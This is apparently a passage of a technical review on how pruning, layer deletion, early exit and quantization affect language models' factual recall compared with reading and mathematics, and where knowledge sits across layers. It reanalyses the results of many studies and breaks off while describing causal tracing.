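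Song and colleagues' comparison of open-book and closed-book answering is more relevant. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on elementary science, with and without supporting evidence, deleting one layer in each test. The evidence raised accuracy and reduced the damage from deletion at almost every depth, with the largest benefits in the middle and deep layers.

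This result fits poorly with the idea that knowledge is stored in shallow layers. If middle and deep layers contributed nothing to recalling facts, one might expect deleting them to hurt equally whether or not the prompt contained the relevant fact. The extra damage in the closed-book condition could mean that these layers store some of the facts or help to retrieve them. It could also occur because evidence in the prompt gives the right option a larger lead over the others, so the same disturbance changes fewer answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives no particular support to shallow storage.

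### Does HellaSwag measure knowledge?

Song and colleagues also use HellaSwag, which they place under "knowledge tasks". Deleting a layer from Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the score, and sometimes raised it slightly, unless the layer was an early one.

Gromov and colleagues class the same benchmark, HellaSwag, as a test of reasoning, and they took the immediate decline in its scores under block removal as a sign that reasoning needs the deep layers. The measurements don't contradict each other, because one study deleted single layers from an 8-billion-parameter model and the other removed blocks from a 70-billion-parameter model. But each conclusion depends on what HellaSwag tests. If it tests knowledge, the block-removal results suggest that deep layers store some of that knowledge, whereas if it tests reasoning, the single-layer results suggest that reasoning mostly needs early layers.

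The benchmark's items test a general sense of how scenes continue, rather than recall of the kind of facts discussed here. In a sample item from *HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. In the right ending he holds up a razor and starts shaving, and in one of the wrong endings he is eating on a ladder. To choose correctly, a model needs to have learned what razors are for, but it doesn't need to recall a name, date or place.

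A model may not even need the question to choose the right ending. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed HellaSwag's question text, which gives the start of the scene, or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, and asked models to choose among the endings. About 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 62% with the question and 47% without it, so roughly 60% of its margin over guessing didn't depend on the question. OLMo 2 32B scored about 87% with the question and 65% without it.

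The wrong endings explain much of this, because an early GPT model generated them. Chizhov and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, annotate all 10,042 validation items. It found language errors among the wrong endings in 68.6% of items and utterly implausible content in 85.1%, such as a tip about using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Length also helps models choose the correct ending. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise.

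HellaSwag therefore largely measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to well-formed text than to clumsy text, so neither "knowledge" nor "reasoning" describes it well. Its similarity to ordinary language-modelling loss would explain both deletion results. Loss rises steadily when researchers remove blocks of layers, and it barely changes when they delete one layer outside the first few.

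The other test that Song and colleagues place under knowledge is MathQA, a set of mathematical problems. Deleting early layers lowered accuracy on it by up to 0.06, and deleting middle layers lowered it too. But MathQA, too, is a doubtful test of factual knowledge.

Their evidence that reasoning depends on deep layers is also mixed, so the results don't support such a clean division between shallow knowledge and deep reasoning. Deleting layer 6 badly hurt Qwen3-8B's performance on GSM8K, as did deleting layer 23 or the final layer, 35. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy depended mainly on shallow and middle layers when it wrote out a chain of thought.

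### Reading the answer from a middle layer

Early exit, in which a model answers from an intermediate layer, offers a harsher comparison of the two formats. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trains models to do this so that they run faster. Its baseline was ordinary Llama models, with the final normalization and output matrix applied halfway through the layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

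| Test | Llama-2-7B, all 32 layers | Exit at 16 | Llama-2-13B, all 40 layers | Exit at 20 | Llama-3-8B, all 32 layers | Exit at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.0 | 38.9 | 55.2 | 49.2 | 66.5 | 27.6 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 31.5 | 60.1 | 35.6 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.5 | 38.6 | 79.4 | 48.8 | 78.7 | 33.9 |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 62.2 | 81.6 | 62.2 | 83.3 | 62.3 |
| Natural Questions | 25.1 | 0.06 | 31.5 | 0.6 | 30.3 | 0 |
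| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 0.6 | 66.2 | 4.4 | 65.5 | 0 |

The last two tests require the model to write its answer. At layer 16, Llama-2-7B kept about two-thirds of its margin over guessing on MMLU but only about 1% of its TriviaQA score. (An appendix expands "TQA" as Textbook Question Answering, probably by mistake, since the results name TriviaQA.) Someone who looked at only one of these tests could conclude that the first half of the model holds most of its knowledge, based on MMLU, or almost none, based on TriviaQA.

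Elhoushi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A multiple-choice answer is one token chosen from two or four candidates, while a written answer takes several tokens, each chosen from thousands. An error in one token can also spoil those that follow.

With answers this short, accumulated errors are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall on TriviaQA. Suppose each token of an answer independently has the same chance $q$ of staying correct after the early exit. For a three-token answer, $q^3$ would have to be about 0.011 to match the fall, so $q$ would be about 0.22. For a five-token answer, $q$ would be about 0.40. Even the first token must usually be wrong, so the size of the vocabulary probably matters more than the length of the answer.

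The models could hardly write coherent text at this depth. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 4.32 to 1,900 when it exited at layer 16, and in a sample of its output at layer 20, it kept repeating the word "bridge". A model in this state would fail a test with open-ended questions even if its middle layer encoded every fact needed. It could still score 38.9% on MMLU because that test ignores every token except the option letters. A model could also get this score without knowing any answers, if it could usually rule out one option and sometimes two.

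Scores on the other multiple-choice tests held up much less well. On HellaSwag, Llama-2-7B kept only a fifth of its margin over guessing. Evaluations of HellaSwag usually compare the probabilities of whole endings rather than letters, so a model that has become very poor at predicting text would be expected to fail. On BoolQ, about 62% of the answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about 62%. All three models in the table fell to almost exactly that figure, so they kept almost no margin over guessing.

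Llama-3-8B's MMLU score also fell nearly to chance. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia at layer 16 was about 110,000, close to what it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that longer training is the reason. When they trained a small Llama model on increasing amounts of text, the perplexity of its last layer fell as expected, but the perplexity of its middle layer rose sharply. Better-trained models may therefore carry information through their middle layers in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Early exit would then give low scores regardless of what the models had stored or retrieved by that point.

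Training the exits removes part of this problem. Elhoushi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on another 52 billion tokens, randomly skipping layers and rewarding correct predictions from intermediate ones. At layer 16, perplexity fell from 1,900 to 8.12, compared with 4.3 at the last layer. MMLU accuracy changed little, from 38.9% to 40.2%. TriviaQA accuracy rose from 0.6% to 11.8%, still far below the trained model's 56.8% with all its layers.

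With a much better read-out, a middle layer reached 84% of the full model's margin on MMLU but only 21% of its TriviaQA score. In one sample, a trained model exiting at layer 20 wrote "The capital of Egypt is a big city" and continued fluently about tourist attractions without naming Cairo. Producing most of the specific answers evidently required the second half of the model. That half may store facts, or retrieval may take more steps than the first half provides. The training also emphasised late exits much more than early ones and changed the model's weights, so the low TriviaQA score doesn't set a limit on what the first half of the original model encoded.

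### Testing the same question in both formats

Average scores don't show whether a model can still select the particular answers it can no longer write. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this question by question in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They pruned individual weights, mainly with WANDA, which ranks weights by their size and the activity that reaches them. They used it to set half of the weights to zero. Every layer stayed in place, so their results can show how damage affects the two answer formats but not what any layer does.

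Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, with 200 questions per language. They kept only the questions that the intact model answered correctly in both formats, then pruned the model and counted how many of those answers it could still select but no longer write. This happened for 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pruned model got few questions wrong in both formats.

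An intermediate format helps to show what matters. In it, the model sees the right answer and three wrong ones but still has to write its choice. Wen and colleagues normalized each drop by the accuracy that could be lost in that format. For example, a fall from 90.0% to 86.8% in multiple choice uses up 3.2 of the 65 points above chance, or about 0.05. The mean normalized drops were:

| Format | Normalized drop |
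|---|---|
| Open generation | 0.21 |
| Generation with the options shown | 0.10 |
| Multiple-choice scoring | 0.05 |

Listing options helped only if one of them was right. Accuracy rose from 46.9% without options to 75.8% when the options included the right answer. It was 42.2% with only the three wrong answers and 32.1% with four unrelated ones. So the options don't help merely by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

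#### Where the lost answers went

When the pruned model could select the correct answer but not write it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. For questions that the intact model got wrong, the median rank was 17. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning usually lowers an answer's rank by a few places rather than erasing it.

They also looked for lost answers by sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated attempts can produce different answers. On 100 questions per language, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Among the 560 questions that the pruned model failed under greedy decoding, ten samples recovered a correct answer for 30.2%.

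Sampling ten answers left about 70% of the pruned model's failures unrecovered, although the intact model couldn't answer many of these questions either. Ten attempts also give any model more chances to guess correctly, but sampling recovered only 19.5% of the intact model's failures. The pruned model's higher recovery rate suggests that pruning moved some correct answers just below the top rank. Recovery ranged from 59% of failures in Swahili to 12% in Bengali and Telugu, so a small drop in rank doesn't account for all the damage.

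Adding one worked example to the prompt also had a large effect. The gap between the intact and pruned models shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. One example can't teach the answers to the other questions, but it may show the model how to phrase an answer, which would mean that some of the original failures were due to format.

The scoring may have created other apparent failures. Wen and colleagues illustrate demotion with the question of when the Azores were discovered. The intact model answered "Around 1427", and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The second answer is consistent with the first but less precise, and the scoring program marked it wrong because it didn't contain the reference text. Similar cases would make open generation look more damaged than it was.

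#### Why this is not yet a test of stored facts

The main limitation here is that the prompts included a passage containing the answer. The pruned model was failing to report something it could read, so the lost answers weren't necessarily facts stored in its weights. The passage also makes the multiple-choice version easier. The wrong options came from other questions, so the right one would often be the only option in the passage, and a model could find it by matching words. Wen and colleagues got nearly the same results with wrong options spelled similarly to the right one, but those options also came from other questions.

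The pattern also varied with model size. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8- and 14-billion versions clearly lost more in open generation than in multiple choice. The smaller versions lost at least as much in multiple choice. Size alone doesn't determine the gap, however, because Phi-3-mini showed a strong one despite being smaller than those two Qwen models. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that larger models may store the relevant signals more redundantly.

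A layer-pruning version would need closed-book questions that the intact model answers correctly both when it writes the answer and when it selects it from a list. Researchers could delete a deep block of layers from one copy of the model and a shallow block of the same size from another. For each question, they would record whether each copy could still write the answer, only select it, or do neither. All the options in a list should be of the same kind, such as four capital cities.

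Even if a deletion had erased a fact, the model would select the right answer from four options a quarter of the time by guessing. If it could no longer write 400 of its former answers, selecting 100 of them correctly would therefore be no sign that any of those facts had survived. Selecting 350 would mean that most had left some trace. The researchers could then repeat the questions with a passage containing the answer in the prompt. If the pruned model couldn't write an answer that it only had to copy, its open-generation score would be a poor measure of its memory.

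If deep layers only read facts out, a model without them should still be able to select most of the answers it can no longer produce, and should rank those answers near the top. If the deep layers held the only copy of the facts, the model's accuracy at selecting answers should fall to chance. A fact spread over many layers would be harder to identify, because the shallow layers might hold enough of it for the model to select the answer but not to write it, which would look much like a read-out failure. Healing the model on text without the tested facts could help distinguish the two cases, though a better read-out might also let the model produce a fact that the deletion had weakened.

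### Free generation is not the whole problem

Experiments by Shrestha and colleagues suggest that pruned models don't always fail when they have to write freely. They deleted one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested each model on three generative tasks: GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval+ and summarization of news articles from XSUM. Deleting certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, and the depth of those layers differed between models. Summarization stayed largely stable, except after deletions that disrupted text generation in general.

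All three tasks require the model to write an answer without a list of options, so that requirement alone can't explain why mathematics and code suffered more. Shrestha and colleagues also measured how repetitive the output became. The text remained largely fluent when they deleted layers at or near those whose loss hurt Qwen and Llama most on mathematics and code. By contrast, deleting layer 24 from Mistral made the model ramble after a valid response but didn't lower its task score.

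One pruned model wrote fluently but failed a problem about how many eggs a flock of chickens lays in a week if each lays six a day. It correctly calculated that there were 32 chickens and set up the multiplication for one day, but gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then made another mistake when multiplying that total by seven. Deleting layer 23 from Qwen led to many more mismatched brackets in its code. Together with the errors on sums that need only one token, these results suggest that the deletions damaged calculation and the tracking of syntax, not just the ability to keep writing.

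Shrestha and colleagues found that pruned models don't always keep their summarization scores, and that removing several layers can damage summarization far more than mathematics. After they removed the last two layers from Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned it on the intact model's answers, it kept 87% of its original score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, but only 4% on XSUM, a summarization test. Mistral kept at most 11% of its XSUM score after losing a quarter of its layers, whichever layer-selection method and fine-tuning data they used.

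None of these tasks isolates factual recall. A summary takes its facts from the article, and most of the difficulty in GSM8K is in the calculation. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" needs only a short answer and no calculation, but the answer has to come from the weights.

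## Closed-book factual recall when parts of a model are removed

Few pruning studies test closed-book recall. Those that do have removed a single layer, individual weights throughout the network, or a separate memory module. In every study that also tested reading from a passage, closed-book recall declined more. Whether it also declined more than mathematics depended on what was removed.

### Deleting one layer

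Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, deleted the layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. They tested each altered model on 1,000 TriviaQA questions without evidence documents and on two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500. They did this for the base version of each model and for three versions trained further, one by instruction tuning, one by distillation from a stronger reasoning model, and one by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

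Deleting any one layer lowered the TriviaQA score a little, but the largest drops were 10–30% and no layer was critical. Mathematics depended more heavily on a few layers. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen or layers 15 and 18 of Llama caused the largest drops in mathematics, of 60–80%, and these layers stayed critical across most variants and at every level of difficulty.

Nepal and colleagues don't specify whether these percentages are percentage points or shares of the original score. An 80-point drop would be impossible for the instruction-tuned Llama if it scored 79.3% on GSM8K, as Shrestha and colleagues measured, but possible for Qwen, which scored 89.4%. The distinction matters more for TriviaQA. If a model originally answered 60% of the questions correctly, a relative drop of 30% would leave 42%, while a drop of 30 points would leave 30%. The larger drop would not be mild, because deleting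 the single most damaging layer would halve the model's recall.

The range also can't include every layer, because removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text. Such a model could hardly have answered 70% as many trivia questions as before. The claim that TriviaQA has no critical layers therefore applies only beyond the first few layers.

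Nepal and colleagues also marked trivia answers leniently. They let the models write up to 8,000 tokens, prompted even the base Llama to think step by step, and counted a response as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. A damaged model could mention several candidates and still get credit, whereas in mathematics a program extracted a numerical answer and checked it. This difference may explain some of the apparent robustness of factual recall.

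Marking is unlikely to explain why some layers matter so much for mathematics alone. At layer 18 of Llama, nearly all the damage came from deleting the MLP, while deleting the attention part had little effect. This MLP evidently does something that matters for mathematics but mostly not for trivia, even though many researchers think models store facts in MLPs. If deleting it had disrupted all the later layers, TriviaQA scores should have fallen too. The experiment found layers that are important for calculation, but no layer whose deletion damaged trivia and spared mathematics, so it did not identify any that specialize in storing facts.

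Nepal and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. They grouped the tokens of a prompt into clusters with similar vectors, first at the output of the first layer and then at each later layer. They compared the groupings using normalized mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, D) = \frac{I(C, D)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(C) + H(D)]}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a grouping and $I(C,D)$ measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. The score is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. On a prompt of mathematics problems, it fell sharply around the critical layers, but on a trivia prompt it hardly changed. They suggest that mathematics requires the model to relate different types of token, such as numbers and operators, and that the critical layers do this.

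They call this analysis exploratory, and it used only one prompt per task. The trivia prompt included the answers to its 20 questions, so the model didn't have to produce them. The result is compatible with factual recall needing less reorganization of the residual stream, but it doesn't show where the facts entered the stream.

### Removing weights from every layer

Before the block-pruning studies, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared how removing individual weights affects recall and reading. They mainly used SparseGPT, which sets some of each layer's weights to zero and adjusts the others to keep the layer's output close to the original. The share set to zero is called the sparsity. For each task, they looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within a relative 5% of the intact models'. The results below are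 averages over four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters.

| Task | Where the answer can come from | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA with evidence | Weights or prompt | 50% |
| Natural Questions with evidence | Weights or prompt | 60% |
| DisentQA | Prompt | 70% |

WebQuestions takes its answers from the Freebase database. DisentQA supplies a passage with a made-up answer that contradicts the real one, and counts only the made-up answer as correct. The more a task let the model rely on the prompt, the more weights the model could lose. The two TriviaQA rows are the closest comparison, although the version with evidence used only the 881 questions whose passages fitted into the prompt, while the closed-book version used 7,993.

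Pruning even improved some scores. OPT-30B's accuracy on DisentQA rose by 9.7%, as one might expect if the lost weights had supported real answers that conflicted with the made-up ones in the passages. But LLaMA-13B also gained 3.5% on Natural Questions, where the passages were truthful and there was no such conflict. Less conflict with stored facts therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

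Jin and colleagues found the same difference between recall and reading in unpruned models. They compared OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same number of tokens. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while on questions with evidence even a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest. The smaller models' layers were intact and had been trained together, so damaged read-out can't explain their weaker recall, and they had probably learned fewer facts.

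In LLaMA-13B, removing 60% of the MLP weights alone reduced accuracy on TriviaQA 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights alone. On a task that required inferring a rule from examples in the prompt, the two kinds of pruning reduced performance about equally. The MLPs contain roughly twice as many weights as the attention parts, so pruning the same percentage removes about twice as many weights, which may explain part of the difference on TriviaQA.

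The pruning affected every layer, so these results don't show at what depth facts are stored. They do show that pruning can harm factual recall sooner than it harms the ability to find answers in a supplied text.

#### More recent models

In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) later tested reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their closed-book test was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They conclude that the number of weights affects knowledge more than reasoning, but their results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model are mixed.

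| Version | MuSiQue (closed-book) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | FOLIO (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 13.3 | 65.6 | 79.8 |
| Half the weights removed | 6.7 | 23.3 | 71.6 |
| All weights kept, rounded to 3 bits | 4.7 | 46.7 | 71.8 |

Removing half the weights cut the score for factual recall (MuSiQue) by half, for competition mathematics (AIME) by almost two-thirds, and for logical reasoning (FOLIO) by only a tenth. Rounding the weights to 3 bits lowered the MuSiQue score even more, although it removed none of them.

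MuSiQue scores also exaggerate the loss of individual facts, because each question requires more than one. If each question required two facts and the model lost facts independently, losing 29% of them would halve the score, since $0.71^2 \approx 0.5$. The other models Zhang and colleagues tested scored too low before pruning to be informative, with the distilled Qwen-32B at 2.7 and the distilled Llama-8B at zero.

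Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *UniComp*. They compared several ways of compressing models and found that these methods largely preserved factual recall but damaged reasoning. However, their knowledge tests are all multiple choice, and their score for retained knowledge divides the compressed model's raw accuracy by the original model's, so it includes points a model could get by guessing.

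Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU changes the comparison. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after Wanda or SparseGPT removed half its weights. In the "2:4" versions, two of every four adjacent weights are zero, a more restrictive pattern.

| Method | MMLU | Margin over guessing kept | GSM8K | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 100% | 76.80 | 100% |
| Wanda | 40.59 | 43% | 19.48 | 25% |
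| SparseGPT | 48.33 | 64% | 36.92 | 48% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.57 | 7% | 4.40 | 6% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.27 | 9% | 9.33 | 12% |

With the less restrictive pattern, MMLU still holds up better than GSM8K, but the gap is modest. With the 2:4 pattern, the model loses nearly all of its performance on both tests. Von Rad and colleagues nevertheless give the 2:4 Wanda model a retained-knowledge score of 61%, partly because guessing earns high scores on several of the component tests. These results are compatible with the losses Jin and colleagues found in closed-book recall and provide little evidence that facts are especially robust.

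### Silencing a dedicated memory

One way to find out what happens when a model loses the place where it stores facts is to build a model with a separate memory and then switch it off. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did this with a module called Engram. At each token position, the module works as follows:

1. It takes the last two and the last three tokens and converts each sequence into addresses in large tables of trained vectors.
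2. It retrieves the vectors at those addresses.
3. It compares them with the current residual stream to decide how strongly to use them.
4. It adds the result to the residual stream.

In simplified form, the strength in the third step is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h) \cdot \operatorname{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $k$ is a vector computed from the retrieved memory, $d$ is their length and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the memory doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ should be close to 0 and the module adds very little.

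The main model has 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters. Of those parameters, 5.7 billion are in a memory that supplies vectors at layers 2 and 15. Suppressing the memory's output, with nothing else changed, reduced scores on factual tests to 29–44% of their original values. TriviaQA was the worst affected, at 29%. Reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93% of their original values.

Guessing explains only a small part of this contrast. Several of the reading tests are multiple choice, so a model can gain points by guessing, while TriviaQA requires a written answer. But on a four-option test where the intact model scored 78%, a model that kept 81% of that score would still keep about 72% of the margin over guessing.

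Cheng and colleagues conclude that the memory module is the main store of the model's knowledge. They caution that the model always had this module during training, so switching it off creates a mismatch that can disturb other abilities. They therefore focus on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, the two extremes, where they consider the results clearest. The mismatch could still affect recall more than reading.

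A comparison with a smaller model from the same study shows how much this caveat matters. The silenced model kept 29% of the original TriviaQA score of 50.7, or about 15. A conventional model with only 4.1 billion parameters, trained on the same text, scored 33.0. The silenced model still had about 21 billion parameters, though it used only a few billion of them for each token. Either training had put most facts into the memory instead of the rest of the network, or the rest contained many facts that it could no longer retrieve.

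The second possibility is quite plausible given how the module works. Each lookup depends on at most three tokens, so the memory can respond to a name such as "Alexander the Great" but not to a whole question about him. The gate opened strongly at the ends of names like this and after set phrases such as "By the way". Cheng and colleagues argue that the module saves the early layers from assembling names out of their parts. They cite an earlier example in which a model took six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales". If the rest of the network had come to rely on the module to recognize names, silencing it would block access to facts stored elsewhere. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because a model can often find an unfamiliar name in a passage by matching its tokens.

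Changing the size of the memory had a surprisingly small effect on recall. A version with 18.5 billion memory parameters, more than three times as many as the main model, scored 51.8 on TriviaQA. A model of the same total size as the main one but with no Engram memory scored 48.8. A model trained with the memory relies on it, but a conventional network can store almost as many of the same facts.

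The experiment is still a useful comparison for single-layer deletion, because removing a component that factual recall depended on heavily caused a large loss of recall and a much smaller loss in reading. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Nepal and colleagues found no single layer whose removal affected recall that much, apart from the earliest, whose removal ruins performance on all tasks.

### Removing blocks of layers

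Removing a block of deep layers and then asking closed-book questions, with and without healing, would test the shallow-storage argument most directly. Few such results have been published, because the usual test suites leave these questions out. *GPTailor* reports 14 benchmark scores for pruned models, including MMLU, BoolQ and XSum but not TriviaQA or Natural Questions. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports per-task results for models with up to 27 billion parameters and cuts of 25% and 37.5%, but only for perplexity and five multiple-choice tests. The generative tasks that Shrestha and colleagues used don't isolate factual recall either.

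Early exit is the closest test to removing a block of layers and healing the rest. Exiting halfway through the layers cut accuracy on Natural Questions almost to zero. But early exit also skips the final layers, so it is a poor substitute.

Of the pruned models in these studies, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth received the most retraining. It was made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the remaining model on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Von Rad and colleagues report that it scored 60.87 on MMLU, compared with 61.38 for the original, but only 29.95 on GSM8K, compared with 76.80.

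The MMLU result shows that the shallower network had room for what MMLU tests, but not that the removed half lacked facts. The training used nearly 300 times as much text as the longest healing run by Gromov and colleagues, and the original model supplied the targets. That is easily enough training to transfer facts into the remaining layers, so premise 4 of the deletion argument fails here.

Long answers don't fully explain the poor GSM8K score. On the one-token sums that Shrestha and colleagues used, the original model got 58% right and the half-depth model 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit. Further fine-tuning did not restore performance on these sums, although the same training brought multiple-choice knowledge back almost completely. Depth therefore seems to matter for calculation in a way that additional training can't easily replace. These scores don't show whether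 the model would also answer TriviaQA questions as well as before.

### Why recall, reading and mathematics fail differently

Removing weights throughout the network harms recall more than it harms reading, but removing a single important layer harms recall less than it harms mathematics. An explanation has to account for both differences, and several proposed explanations address only one.

#### Facts spread over many layers

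If facts are spread thinly across layers, no single deletion should erase many of them, which fits the even, fairly small losses on TriviaQA. The losses from removing many layers would then depend on how the model combines what different layers hold.

Suppose we delete layers at random from a 32-layer model. The table compares three simple cases. In the first, each fact depends on one layer. In the second, each fact depends on five layers, and the model needs all five to recall it. In the third, each fact also depends on five layers, but any one of them is enough.

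| Layers deleted | Facts lost: one layer each | Facts lost: all five needed | Facts lost: any one of five enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 79% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 50% | 98% | 2% |

When recall needs all five layers, deleting one layer eliminates 16% of the facts and deleting half the model eliminates nearly all of them. A mild loss from deleting one layer is therefore compatible with a collapse after a large cut, even without a threshold or critical layer. The calculation is the same if some of the five layers store the fact and others only read it out, so these losses wouldn't show how many layers store it.

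The 10–30% range on TriviaQA is closest to the middle case, but it comes from the worst deletions, so the average loss may be much smaller. Real layers also differ in importance, and researchers don't remove blocks at random. The table shows only that the two observations don't contradict each other.

#### No text to fall back on

A model that reads a passage can answer correctly even if it stores the fact only weakly, but in closed-book answering it has no other source. Adding a relevant passage should therefore restore many of the lost answers, as Jin and colleagues found after weight pruning. This explanation also fits the smaller damage that Song and colleagues saw on OpenBookQA when the prompt contained evidence.

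This explanation doesn't account for errors in mathematics. A GSM8K problem supplies all the numbers in the prompt, but deleting one critical layer can still make the model's answer wrong, so a model can lose the ability to calculate with numbers it has been given.

#### Limited storage capacity

Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters a model needs to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts. Learning from the prompt may rely on a general procedure that the model reuses for every task. For example, a model can copy a capital's name from a passage in much the same way whether the passage is about Australia or Peru, but knowing Australia's capital doesn't help it store Peru's.

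A simple calculation shows what a capacity limit would imply. Let a network with $N$ weights store at most $c$ bits per weight, and let $u$ be the share of this capacity that it uses. After we remove a share $s$ of the weights, the largest share of the stored information that can survive is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{1-s}{u}\right)$$

If the network stored as much information as its weights could hold, removing half of them must destroy at least half the information, but a network using only half its capacity could in principle lose half its weights without losing any facts.

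Jin and colleagues removed 30% of the weights and kept about 95% of the TriviaQA score. If the score is proportional to the amount of stored information, and pruning doesn't increase how much each remaining weight can hold, the original models used at most 74% of their capacity. Pruning methods don't repack the information perfectly, so the true figure could be lower. The calculation also ignores any information that the positions of the zeroed weights might carry.

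A capacity limit explains why smaller models know less and why factual recall declines before reading comprehension does, but it doesn't explain the role of depth. If a 32-layer network were full, removing any one layer would have to erase at least 3% of its information. A capacity limit also doesn't explain why mathematics depends on layer 23 in one model and on layers 15 and 18 in another.

The flat MMLU scores that Gromov and colleagues found are hard to explain if Llama-2-70B's storage was full and every layer held an equal share. Losing half of its facts should have lowered its score from 69% to about 47%, assuming the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Either the model had unused capacity or its deep layers held less than their share of the knowledge MMLU tests. The second possibility would support a weak version of the shallow-storage view, in which deep layers hold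 some facts, but fewer than shallow layers do.

Rounding a model's weights is another test, because it reduces the information in each weight without removing any weights. Zhang and colleagues rounded the 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits with three methods. Its MuSiQue score fell from 13.3 to between 10.3 and 12.0, while its AIME score stayed between 63.4 and 66.7. We would expect this if recall needed more of the available capacity than mathematics did. But the MuSiQue scores are so low that a few questions could account for the difference, and rounding to 3 bits damaged both abilities.

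#### Chains of steps

A single bad step can make a mathematics answer wrong. If an answer takes $n$ independent steps and each succeeds with probability $q$, the answer is correct with probability $q^n$. Suppose a deletion lowers $q$ from 0.99 to 0.85. A one-step task then loses 14% of its score, while the score on an eight-step task falls from 92% to 27%, a relative loss of about 70%. These losses happen to fall within the ranges that Nepal and colleagues report for TriviaQA and mathematics.

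In one example, Llama without layer 15 correctly set up the division of 20 by 8 but gave the result as 4 instead of 2.5. It then made a second mistake in a later step, as in the pruned model's egg calculation.

If accumulated errors were the whole explanation, though, TriviaQA should show smaller dips at the same critical layers. Nepal and colleagues found no such pattern, although a 14-point dip would stand out with 1,000 questions, where random error is about 1.5 points. The failures on one-token sums are also evidence against that explanation. Long chains probably make the losses in mathematics larger, but the critical layers must be doing something that factual recall uses much less.

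#### Which questions fail

Total scores alone can't show whether facts are spread over many layers or a few answers are so fragile that any disturbance would change them. Suppose that deleting layer 10 and deleting layer 20 each make a model lose 10% of its correct TriviaQA answers. If each layer held different facts, only about a tenth of the answers lost in one deletion would also be lost in the other, as expected by chance. If the same answers were lost both times, the more likely cause would be that the intact model gave them only slightly higher probability than the alternatives.

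Ranking the lost answers, as Wen and colleagues did for questions with passages, would also help. If one layer alone supplied a fact, the correct answer should fall far down the ranking when that layer is removed, while an answer that had only a narrow lead should drop only a few places. Both checks need only the answers and token probabilities for each question, which single-layer experiments already produce.

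## Where other methods place facts across depth

Deleting a layer disturbs so much of what a model does that the damage is hard to attribute to lost facts. Other methods take a single fact that the model can recall and trace it through the network. The results mostly show that recall begins in the lower and middle layers and finishes in the upper ones, but they differ on how much of the fact the upper layers supply.

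### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the internal vectors that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its vectors at every token and layer.
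2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer. Later layers then compute as usual.

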